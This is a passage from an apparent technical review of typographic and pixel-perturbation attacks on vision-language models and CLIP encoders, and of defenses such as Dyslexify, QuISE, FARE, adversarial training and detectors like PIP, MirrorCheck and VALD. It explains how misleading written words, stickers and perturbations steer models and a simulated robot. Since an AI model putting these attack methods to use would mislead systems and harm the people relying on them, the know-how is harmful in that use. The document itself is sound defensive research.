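The encoder alone chose the written word about two thirds of the time, while the largest LLaVA, which uses the same encoder, chose it only 15% of the time, so the object could still be identified from the encoder's output. LLaVA's language model receives the whole grid of image vectors, so it can learn to distinguish a word on a note from the object beside it.

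Size explains only part of the improvement, which Westerhoff and colleagues attribute to larger language models. LLaVA did no better at 13B than at 7B, Gemma did worse at 12B than at 4B, and Llama at 90B did worse than LLaVA at 34B. Some newer small models are also much harder to fool. Qwen2.5-VL, with only 7B parameters, scored about 90% on the handwritten images in tests by Lu and colleagues.

A more robust encoder didn't help by itself. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA with an encoder whose score, when tested alone, fell 25 points on images with misleading handwriting, compared with 65 for the usual encoder. The resulting model was no more robust than the original and did worse on other benchmarks.

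### Words chosen to fit the question

The words in SCAM are unrelated to the objects beside them. In self-generated attacks, by contrast, which Qraitem and colleagues introduced in 2024, a vision-language model writes misleading text to suit the context. SceneTAP, which Cao and colleagues published at a 2025 conference, plans the words and their position together so the text looks like a natural part of the scene.

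Lu and colleagues tested four models on all three kinds of attack. The figures are accuracy on attacked images, in percent.

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

A good score on SCAM is evidently weak evidence of resistance to well-chosen words. Harder questions could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. In a sample of 600 questions, with 200 from each collection, the first two models averaged 88.9% on clean images. Even if they answered every question in the other two collections correctly, they must have averaged at least about 67% on the self-generated set.

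In the same sample, the meaning of the words mattered more than their appearance. The attack lowered average accuracy to 57.1%. Mild blurring, fading, rotating, shrinking or changing the font raised it only to 64.6%, while removing the words or destroying their meaning raised it to 86.6%.

Lu and colleagues then replaced the attack words in 1,810 images with other words, varying whether these were relevant to the question and whether they matched the image. When the replacement was a possible answer to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower if the image did not support it than if it did. Replacements that were irrelevant to the question had little effect, whether or not they matched the image. If the user asks about the color of a cloth, the word "blue" on the wall can mislead the model, but "Tuesday" probably won't. The clean question helps determine which false words influence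 the model, so an attacker who can guess the question can choose words accordingly.

### When the instruction names the attacker's word

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested typographic attacks on a simulated household robot. The robot received a clean text instruction to find an object, such as a cup, and carry it somewhere. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface the robot would pass before reaching the real object.

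The robot uses CLIP to score how well each thing it sees matches the instruction. Real targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker reading "cup" could score in the same range as a real cup, so no threshold would reliably exclude the sticker without also excluding real targets. Once the robot accepts a match, it records the object's location on a map and doesn't check again before grasping.

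Without an attack, the robot got as far as carrying the right object to its destination in only 59 of 1,199 trials. With the sticker in place, it picked up the wrong thing in 40 of those 59 trials (67.8%). It took the sticker itself 37 times and a knife in front of a sticker three times.

This rate doesn't measure the risk from robots in use, because Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP component themselves to represent other designs. The original software identified objects with a detector that they say is not vulnerable to written words. The experiment does show why an untampered instruction may offer no protection. The system searches for whatever best matches the instruction, so an attacker can mislead it by writing a word from the instruction in the room.

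### Telling the model to ignore the writing

The simplest way to use clean text as a defense is to include a warning. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their multiple-choice question, and the models remained about as vulnerable as before. This warning is abstract, and a model might respond better to a plain instruction to ignore words on notes, but the researchers did not test one.

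A more elaborate method, artifact-aware prompting, first asks the model to look for suspicious text or logos, then asks the original question with those findings included. Lu and colleagues found that it raised InternVL's accuracy on digital SCAM images from 67.6% to 91.0%, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on handwritten ones from 92.9% to 86.9%. Across all the attacks, the changes in the four models' accuracy ranged from −0.8 to +11.9 points. For LLaVA-OneVision, the method also made 13% of the answers that had been correct under attack wrong.

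Prompts also appear to have limited control over what a model reads. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) overlaid two texts in each image, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. People read both correctly in 96% of the images. Six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could usually read only the outlined text. Even with a prompt that described both texts and explained step by step how to read them, no model transcribed the shaded text correctly in more than 1% of the images, and some invented text in its place.

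When the researchers reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases. A detailed instruction had failed to get the models to read it. The researchers were testing transcription, not trying to mislead the models, but the result suggests that a prompt can't always direct a model to the right part of an image.

### Switching off the parts of CLIP that read

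Dyslexify, the defense that Hufe and colleagues developed, changes the encoder instead of the prompt. Each encoder layer has several attention heads, components that gather information from different parts of the image. The method looks for heads that concentrate on writing. For a head $h$, the score is

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in W(x)}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that the head gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the summary vector, and $W(x)$ is the set of patches that contain writing. The procedure is as follows:

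1. Compute the score for every head, using 10,000 photographs with words added along the bottom.
2. Starting with the highest-scoring head, set its contribution to the summary vector to zero.
3. Leave the head off if this improves accuracy on attacked images. Otherwise turn it back on and try the next.
4. Stop before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

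The method switches off some of a model's attention heads and requires no retraining. It switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest of five models and at most about 10% of the heads in any of them. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 percentage points on ImageNet images with a wrong class name written on them, and by 12 to 17 points on a separate set of handwritten attacks. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images changed by less than one point.

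Hufe and colleagues also tried Dyslexify on a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding a misleading label to the image lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4%. Classifying skin lesions rarely requires reading text, so the method suits this task. On a test of reading single words, the five modified models lost between 9 and 31 points, and one fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. The researchers therefore don't recommend the modified models for tasks that need text recognition.

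Hufe and colleagues tested a simpler defense, which used a text-detection program to find the writing in an image and blurred it until it was unreadable. Blurring beat Dyslexify on attacked ImageNet images for all five models, by 11 points in one case, with almost no loss on ordinary images. However, it adds a processing step for every image and removes accurate text along with misleading text.

Dyslexify may also do little for chat models. It stops text in the image from affecting CLIP's summary vector, but not the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that they can't test an adaptive attack because an attacker can't compute gradients through written words. But an attacker can try many words, sizes and positions without gradients and keep whichever works best.

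### Using the question to choose which words to edit

QuISE, from Lu and colleagues, removes text from an image only if it might affect the answer. It works with commercial models because it requires only their answers, and it can be used without knowing whether an image contains an attack.

1. The vision-language model reads the words in the image, and a text-recognition program locates them.
2. The same model receives the question and selects the words that could influence its answer. If there are none, its original answer stands.
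3. The system finds two replacements for each selected word that are irrelevant to both the question and the image.
4. It makes two edited images, using one set of replacements in each, and asks the question about both.

With $y_0$ for the answer to the original image and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers to the edited ones, the final answer is

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}y_1 & \text{if } y_1=y_2 \text{ and both are valid}\\ y_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

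For the clock beside the word "taxi", both edited images still show a clock, so the two answers should agree and replace the wrong one. If someone asks what a street sign says, the edited signs show two different words, so the answers should disagree and the system keeps its original reading.

Across the three collections of attacks, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 72.7% to 85.8%. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused, depending on the model. It made about 1% or less of the answers that were correct under attack wrong, but this figure doesn't include the loss of accuracy on tasks that depend on reading.

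Lu and colleagues measured how much QuISE lowers scores on 1,000 questions about text in clean images. Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score with QuISE, but 40% with only one edited image and no check for agreement. On ordinary recognition tasks that didn't require reading, QuISE didn't change any correct answer to a wrong one in about 9,000 predictions.

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to beat QuISE. Since the model under attack also selects which words matter, an attacker could try to influence that selection, for example by writing in the image that a particular label is irrelevant. Words that the text-recognition program misses would also remain unedited.

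Even without such an attack, the question helps identify which words are relevant but not whether they are true. Suppose a user asks what is in a jar of white powder labeled "salt". If irrelevant words replace the label, the model may guess "sugar" both times, and QuISE will discard a correct label. Such errors probably explain part of the loss on reading tasks. The opposite error, accepting false text, occurs when the text is the only evidence. If an attacker changes a price tag and the user asks for the price, the edited images contain no price on which the model's answers could agree, so QuISE returns the attacker's figure.

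## The view that the vision encoder decides, and what multimodal training adds

Dyslexify repairs CLIP and does not change the prompt. Many researchers take the same approach to pixel perturbations. They argue that an image-only attack does its damage in the vision encoder, before the language model receives anything, so the encoder is the part to fix. In their view, the wording of the prompt matters little because it cannot restore information that the image features have lost.

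Malik and colleagues built several versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different vision encoders, to test where the damage occurs. They computed altered images on one version and showed them to the others. The version with ordinary CLIP scored 126.5 CIDEr on unaltered COCO images. Images altered at 8/255 to fool a version with an unrelated encoder lowered this only to 113.8, although ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to attacks aimed at it. Images computed on a version whose encoder was derived from CLIP lowered it to 44.9. If the shared language model were the main weak point, the images computed on the unrelated encoder should have done more harm.

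*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gave one model two encoders, ordinary CLIP and a robust one. Under attack at 4/255, the model scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone and 12.4 for CLIP alone. The language model had a clean prompt and mostly sound image features from the robust encoder, yet the corrupted features from CLIP still ruined its captions. It had presumably learned in training to rely on CLIP, which gives better captions on clean images.

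### Training an encoder on altered images

The standard way to make an encoder robust is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer runs a few steps of PGD against the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The developer must compute new perturbations throughout training because the old ones become less effective as the model changes. According to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), this often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Most researchers have therefore started with a pretrained CLIP model and trained it briefly on perturbed ImageNet images.

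TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses text to guide this training. It compares each altered image $z$ with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and raises the probability of the correct one:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(z,t_y)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000}e^{s(z,t_k)}}$$

Here $s$ is CLIP's cosine similarity, $t_k$ is the text for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. The text encoder stays fixed.

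Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with TeCoA. First, it protects the image's position relative to 1,000 class names but can distort its position relative to all other text. Second, its training uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so the lengths can change arbitrarily. This doesn't affect CLIP, but LLaVA's projection layer receives the vectors without normalization and was trained on those of the original encoder.

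Their own method, FARE, uses no text or labels. It finds the perturbation that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original CLIP's output for the clean image, and trains the encoder to reduce that distance:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the encoder in training and $f_0$ is the original. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would match the old one exactly on clean images and would resist perturbations within the budget. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that when an image vector moves only a short distance, its similarity to any text changes only slightly. The training takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

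They put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining anything else. Both hardened encoders below were trained at 4/255, the same budget as the attack.

| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

Both encoders make a large difference with the prompt unchanged. FARE, which trains without text, also keeps more of the clean performance than TeCoA, which trains with it, so training with text isn't necessarily better. Sim-CLIP, a later text-free method, also keeps the encoder's output close to the original CLIP's.

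### Encoders trained on far more data

Keeping an encoder close to the original CLIP makes it easy to swap in, but limits how much it can change. *Robust-LLaVA* tried two larger encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, that others had already hardened by training them first on altered web images, with CLIP's text encoder as the classifier, and then on altered ImageNet pictures. It connected each encoder to LLaVA's language model and put the combined model through the usual LLaVA training with clean images.

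| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 8.9 |
| ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 | 43.9 | 25.1 | 15.9 |
| ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

At 4/255, ViT-G loses 31% of its clean caption score and FARE loses 70%. But ViT-G's clean score is 7 points below FARE's and 16 below ordinary CLIP's. The gap with ordinary CLIP is much wider for reading text in clean images, where ViT-G answers barely half as many questions correctly. ViT-G has about a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for the CLIP encoder behind FARE, so the table doesn't show whether its greater robustness comes from the model's size, the amount of data or the kind of training.

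### What image–text pretraining adds

Malik and colleagues returned to this question in June 2026. They wanted to know which robust encoders would work well with a language model before paying to train each combination, and used a test they call CLIP alignment:

1. Keep the robust encoder $\phi_r$ and the ordinary CLIP encoder $\phi_c$ fixed.
2. Use ImageNet pictures to train a single matrix $W$ that brings $W\phi_r(x)$ as close as possible to $\phi_c(x)$.
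3. Classify images from other datasets by comparing $W\phi_r(x)$ with CLIP's vectors for the class names, while attacking the images with ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

A matrix can only recombine information already in the encoder's output. A high score therefore means that the robust encoder represents the distinctions that CLIP's text vectors express, and still does so under a small perturbation. In *Robust-LLaVA*'s version of this test, ViT-H and ViT-G scored between 40% and 85%, depending on the dataset. Encoders hardened only on ImageNet did much worse, scoring below 60% on every dataset.

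The difference may arise because an encoder trained only to sort pictures into 1,000 classes can discard whatever doesn't help with that task, such as how many people are present or what a sign says. Web captions mention such details, so an encoder that must match altered images to captions has to keep them and make them stable. However, the test also favors ViT-H and ViT-G because it measures agreement with CLIP, and both learned from CLIP's own text encoder.

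Scores from a complete LLaVA model are better evidence. The table averages them over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with a staged APGD attack at 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | ImageNet, without text | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
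| Sim-CLIP | ImageNet, without text | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classes only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| ViT-G | Web image–text pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web image–text pairs only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Malik and colleagues report gains under attack of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points in question accuracy from training the whole model around a robust encoder, based on comparing AdvXLCLIP-L with FARE. The two encoders are the same size, so size doesn't explain the gains, but they were trained on very different amounts of data. The paper describes FARE as a plug-and-play baseline but also lists it among models given standard LLaVA training, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from fitting the language model to the new encoder.

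They conclude that multimodal adversarial pretraining is the critical factor and that scale alone isn't enough, but the results don't fully separate the effects of the two. The image-only encoder in the LLaVA comparison, ViT-B/16, is smaller than the others and was trained on far fewer images. A proper control would be an encoder of the same size, adversarially trained on the same web images without their captions.

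The best available evidence on this point comes from ViT-H, which exists with and without the final round of ImageNet training. Without that round, it scores 57.2 rather than 43.9 on attacked COCO images, and 42.3% rather than 21.0% on clean TextVQA questions. Training on class labels evidently removed useful features that the image–text stage had preserved. This fits the claim that rich text produces better features, although the loss could also come from ImageNet's pictures being less varied than those on the web.

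*Double Visual Defense* also supports this view, using an encoder trained on altered images from the start. The training used about 5.8 billion samples and an equal mix of original web captions and machine-written ones. In LLaVA, the encoder scored 120.1 on clean COCO images and 100.1 at 4/255, compared with 106.8 and 52.8 for FARE. Its clean score nearly matches ordinary CLIP's 121.7, so robustness need not reduce clean performance much if the training is large enough. The encoder is larger than the one behind FARE, and training it took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. This evidence overlaps with that of Malik and colleagues, who used ViT-H and ViT-G encoders that Wang and Xie had helped to develop.

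### Hardening the rest of the model

A developer can also apply adversarial training to the part of the model that processes the prompt. Malik and colleagues did this during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions about images. They computed each perturbation through the whole model at 4/255, with the training question in the prompt. They then updated the projection layer and the language model but kept the encoder fixed.

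With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised the average caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. The 1.9-point caption gain is small beside the 28 points that separate AdvXLCLIP-L from FARE, which is good evidence that the encoder matters most. On questions, the 4.3-point gain is over a third of the difference between the encoders, so the language side matters more there than it does for captions.

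The same training damaged a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. On clean images, its caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both stayed at zero under attack. Wang, Xie and their coauthors had already tried this combination and report a "completely crashed model". A likely reason is that the altered features contain too little of the original image. The language model is then trained to give correct answers from features that don't support them, and it loses its ability to use good features as well.

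The two studies differ on whether the encoder should keep learning at this stage. When Malik and colleagues let it change, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. *Double Visual Defense* let its encoder change at one twentieth of the usual rate, and training at 8/255 raised accuracy on VQA v2 images attacked at the same budget from 41.1% to 52.4%. The slower rate may have preserved what the encoder had already learned.

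Successful attacks also look different on hardened models. Wang, Xie and their coauthors tried to make their models write a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. At 16/255, parts of the sentence seemed to appear as visible writing in the perturbations. The search for faint noise had begun to produce a typographic attack, which adversarial training on small perturbations isn't designed to stop. The researchers suggest also training on images with misleading words, but leave this for later work.

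### Detailed captions or class names

Web-scale training changes too many things at once to show what the text itself contributes. In July 2025, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen published a smaller, better controlled comparison in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. They hardened a CLIP encoder on the same ImageNet pictures each time and varied the text.

A multimodal model first wrote a description of up to about 50 words for every training image. The new method, QT-AFT, then combined FARE's loss with a second term that keeps each altered image close to its own description and away from the others in the batch:

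$$L=\|f(z_i)-f_0(x_i)\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the description of image $i$, $\tau$ is a scaling constant and $\lambda$, set to 10, is the weight of the text term. During training, the perturbations are chosen to raise this loss, so they push the image away from everything the description mentions, whereas raising TeCoA's loss only requires pushing it away from the class name. To compare the two kinds of text directly, the researchers also trained a version with class names in the second term.

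The scores are average accuracies, in percent, on 16 datasets not used in training. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at 4/255.

| Training | Text | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Class names | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| FARE | None | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE plus class names | Class names | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| QT-AFT | Detailed captions | 51.6 | 25.8 |

Captions beat class names by 2.5 points under attack and 1.9 points on clean images. The benefit appears on unfamiliar datasets, while on ImageNet the version with class names was more robust, at 26.9% against 19.6% for captions. This suggests that class names tie the encoder to the categories it trained on.

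The researchers also edited the captions to see which words mattered. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average accuracy under attack from 25.8% to 24.3%, removing nouns lowered it to 23.2%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 24.0%. Captions with only nouns still gave 25.6%, so most of the benefit may come from naming more things in the picture. On a dataset of textures, where the class names are adjectives, removing nouns raised accuracy under attack from 14.6% to 20.8%. The best training text therefore depends on what users will ask the encoder to recognize.

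The advantage is less clear in the larger CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses. Across 12 datasets, captions raised average clean accuracy from FARE's 54.5% to 57.2%, but accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 24.7% against 25.5%. The deficit comes from one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer. FARE scored exactly 48.0% on it with and without an attack, as a model would if it gave every image the same answer. Without PCAM, accuracy under attack is slightly higher with captions, at 24.3% against 23.5%.

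A newer comparison also found little benefit from captions. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) hardened a smaller CLIP encoder with each of seven methods and attacked it at 2/255. Average accuracy under attack was 26.3% for TeCoA, 29.3% for FARE and 29.9% for QT-AFT, which trains with captions.

Methods that used CLIP's knowledge of language in other ways did better. AGFT, which scored 33.6%, replaces the single correct class name with the original CLIP's similarity scores for all the candidates. TRAG, the researchers' own method, scored 35.1%. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent the words in known texts, records the directions in which the text encoder's output moves, and penalizes the image encoder most for drifting in those directions. This protects distinctions that the text encoder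 can express even when no training caption mentions them. TRAG also had the highest clean accuracy among the defenses, at 59.6%, compared with 65.6% for the original CLIP.

### Text in training and text in the prompt

These results support the claim that language used in training can make an encoder more robust, but they don't show that clean text protects a model at inference. In the QT-AFT experiments, the captions are used only during training. The trained encoder is then tested with ordinary class names, which the attacker knows and uses to compute the perturbation. Any benefit from the captions therefore comes from the encoder's changed weights and would remain even if the user's prompt were uninformative.

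The evidence that the prompt protects the model is much weaker. *Robust-LLaVA* reports an earlier run of the test that added warnings and irrelevant text to the captioning prompt. The most effective addition, a sentence unrelated to the picture, raised the COCO score at 4/255 from 3.0 to 5.3 with ordinary CLIP and from 76.8 to 87.7 with ViT-G.

A description of the correct object in the prompt, like the one Cui, Aparcedo and their coauthors gave LLaVA, can supply the answer even when an attack has corrupted the encoder's output. The view that the encoder decides the outcome is therefore best supported for ordinary questions and instructions, which contain little information about the image.

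With ordinary CLIP, random changes to the image helped far more than changes to the prompt. Malik and colleagues added noise to each picture just before LLaVA received it. The noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and lowered its scores on clean images only slightly. The gain held when the attacker expected noise and averaged the attack over many noisy copies.

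Measurements of the image features help explain the difference. For ordinary CLIP, the features of an altered image and its clean original had an average cosine similarity of 0.53. Adding noise raised it to 0.71, so the noise repaired part of the damage before the language model received the features. A new prompt can't do this in LLaVA because the encoder never receives the text. In the model with a robust encoder and adversarial instruction tuning, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise hardly changed it.

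Noise is still a weaker defense than a robust encoder. Malik and colleagues found that noise does not protect against attackers who have full knowledge of the model and the defense, and they recommend it only when the attacker doesn't know how the image is processed before it reaches the model.

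## The view that clean text helps as a separate check: detecting and repairing altered images

Some defenders accept that text in the prompt gives little protection, because the model combines it with corrupted image features into a single answer. They use some text separately to test whether the model responds to the image as it would to an ordinary one. If it doesn't, they can reject the image or try to repair the output. The voting in PDA, the defense by Xu and colleagues, and the edited images in QuISE are partly checks of this kind.

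The value of a check depends on where its text comes from. Text from the user and test questions written by the defender don't depend on the pixels, but the user's text usually contains little information about the picture, and the test questions contain none. A caption generated by the model under attack can be detailed, but if the image has been altered, the caption isn't independent evidence of what the original photograph shows. The main methods use defender-written text or generated captions.

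### Asking an unrelated question

In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) detect altered images with a question unrelated to the picture. They developed the method mainly on InstructBLIP, which passes 32 image vectors to its language model.

1. Take 5,000 COCO photographs and compute an altered version of each, using a whole-model PGD attack at 8/255.
2. Show the model all 10,000 images with the question "Is there a clock?"
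3. Ignore the answer. Record how much attention the model gives each image vector as it generates the first word. Keeping the highest value among the attention heads in each of the 32 layers leaves 1,024 numbers.
4. Train a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, to separate clean images from altered ones.

Checking a new image takes one extra run of the model. The researchers chose a yes/no question because its attention patterns were more regular than those of other questions, which makes deviations easier to spot. A decision rule using just two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of altered images and wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones.

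On 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered COCO images, the full classifier caught 96.5% of whole-model attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught every encoder-only attack, but the reported false-alarm rate was 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the difference between the training and test attacks. That explanation can't be right if the clean images were comparable, because false alarms are errors on clean images. On ImageNet photographs, the rate was 10% for both kinds of attack, and the encoder-only results for the two datasets are identical. The encoder-only COCO result may therefore be a copying error, and the false alarms on ImageNet probably arise because the detector was trained on COCO photographs.

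With two more questions, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", the detector flagged an image only when all three questions triggered an alarm. This lowered the false-alarm rate on ImageNet to 5.7%, and the detector still caught 90% of whole-model attacks. It also caught at least 98% of images from Attack-Bard, a transfer attack, with false alarms on 4% to 11% of clean images, depending on the version of InstructBLIP.

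Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. The single-question detector caught 83% of whole-model attacks at 4/255 but only 38% at 2/255, which is still large enough for a thorough attack to ruin an ordinary LLaVA's answers. Training the classifier on smaller perturbations might close some of this gap.

### Scoring the image against many prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, apply a similar idea to CLIP. They wrote 70 general prompts in seven categories (animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants). CLIP scores the image against each prompt, as it does with class names, and the detector reduces the 70 scores to 43 numbers. Most describe the average, spread and highest score in each category. Others measure whether related prompts receive similar scores, how far the scores differ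 from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or altered.

The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Across three datasets, three encoders and five attacks, the detector scored between 91% and nearly 100% when trained on the attack used in the test. It scored at least 90% on the other four attacks when trained only on PGD. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it caught 92.9% of PGD images with a 5% false-alarm rate.

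The prompts account for only part of this result. At the same false-alarm rate, the category scores alone caught 74.1%, and adding the comparison with slightly changed copies raised this to 88.3%. Much of the signal therefore comes from how fragile the perturbation is, which random image transformations also exploit. On Tiny-ImageNet, CLIP's ordinary confidence in its chosen class name sometimes worked better than the response profile. For the CW attack on one encoder, confidence had a ROC-AUC of 99.5%, compared with 91.7% for the response profile.

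### Turning the caption back into a picture

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, use the attacked model's own caption:

1. The model captions the image.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates a new picture from the caption.
3. One or more image encoders turn both pictures into vectors, and the system computes their cosine similarity.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, the system flags the original image.

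Suppose an attack makes the model describe a dog on a beach as a plate of pasta. The picture generated from that caption will show pasta, and a second encoder that still recognizes the dog will give the two images a low similarity score. The caption is useful because it repeats the model's error, but the independent evidence comes from the second encoder.

A simpler check is to compare the caption directly with the image using CLIP. When the researchers tested this, it was right only 51% to 62% of the time, little better than guessing. The attack had probably also moved the image closer to the false caption in CLIP's vector space.

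The main tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images. Averaging across five CLIP encoders, MirrorCheck caught 83% to 90% of images from one targeted transfer attack on four captioning and question-answering models, and wrongly flagged 10% to 17% of clean images. Accuracy was lower for some chat models, at about 66% for MiniGPT-4. The full process took 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds when the picture was generated in fewer steps.

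MirrorCheck can find only errors that affect the caption. The conversation attack by Schlarmann and Hein leaves a model's answers normal until the user raises a topic chosen by the attacker. The caption of such an image could be correct, in which case the generated picture would match the image and MirrorCheck would miss the attack.

### Combining captions into a corrected answer

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, try to recover a correct description as well as detect the attack. The method has four stages:

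1. **Compare image vectors.** The system makes ten changed copies of the image using slight crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. If their vectors are on average close enough to the original's, it accepts the model's ordinary answer. The threshold lets about 95% of clean images through.
2. **Write captions.** For the remaining images, the model captions the original and all ten copies separately.
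3. **Compare captions.** A small language model turns the captions into vectors. If they agree closely, the system keeps the original caption.
4. **Merge.** Otherwise, a larger language model receives the 11 captions without the image. It keeps objects and details that appear in most of them, and drops those found only in the original caption or in a few others.

In one example, the altered image shows a bench in a snowy park, but the model's first caption describes a coconut beauty product. The captions of the changed copies mostly mention snow, trees and a wooden bench. One adds a bird and another a green object on a tree. The merged caption keeps only the bench and the snowy setting.

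The table shows sentence-similarity scores between LLaVA's captions and human captions for 1,000 COCO images. The attacks had a budget of 16/255. MF-ii and MixAttack target the vision encoder, while M-Attack is a transfer attack that uses cropping to make its perturbations harder to remove.

| Defense | Clean images | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.268 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
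| FARE | 0.672 | 0.570 | 0.586 | 0.517 |
| VALD | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.673 |

VALD restores most of the lost quality. It also scored higher than FARE at 8/255, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because FARE was trained only on perturbations up to 4/255.

Across three models, VALD detected 91% to 99.9% of altered images and flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. When attacks are rare, even a 4% false-alarm rate means that many alarms are false. If 50 of 1,000 images are altered and the system flags all 50 plus 4% of the clean ones, 38 of its 88 alarms are false. If only one image in 1,000 is altered, about 40 of every 41 alarms are false. This would be a serious problem for a system that refuses suspicious images. VALD instead merges captions of the flagged image, which doesn't make the result worse when the image is clean, so a false alarm mainly increases processing time from about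 2 seconds to about 23.

The attack can affect VALD's text, because the same model writes every caption from a version of the same altered image. The method works when the changed copies weaken the perturbation. In one failure, a noisy image showed two motorcycles, but most of the captions mentioned three, and so did the merged caption. Adding more copies doesn't always help. Under M-Attack, the score rose from 0.532 with four copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve.

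### Using text to clean the image

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. Diffusion purification adds random noise to hide the perturbation, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and restore a natural picture. Text can guide the restoration towards the right content.

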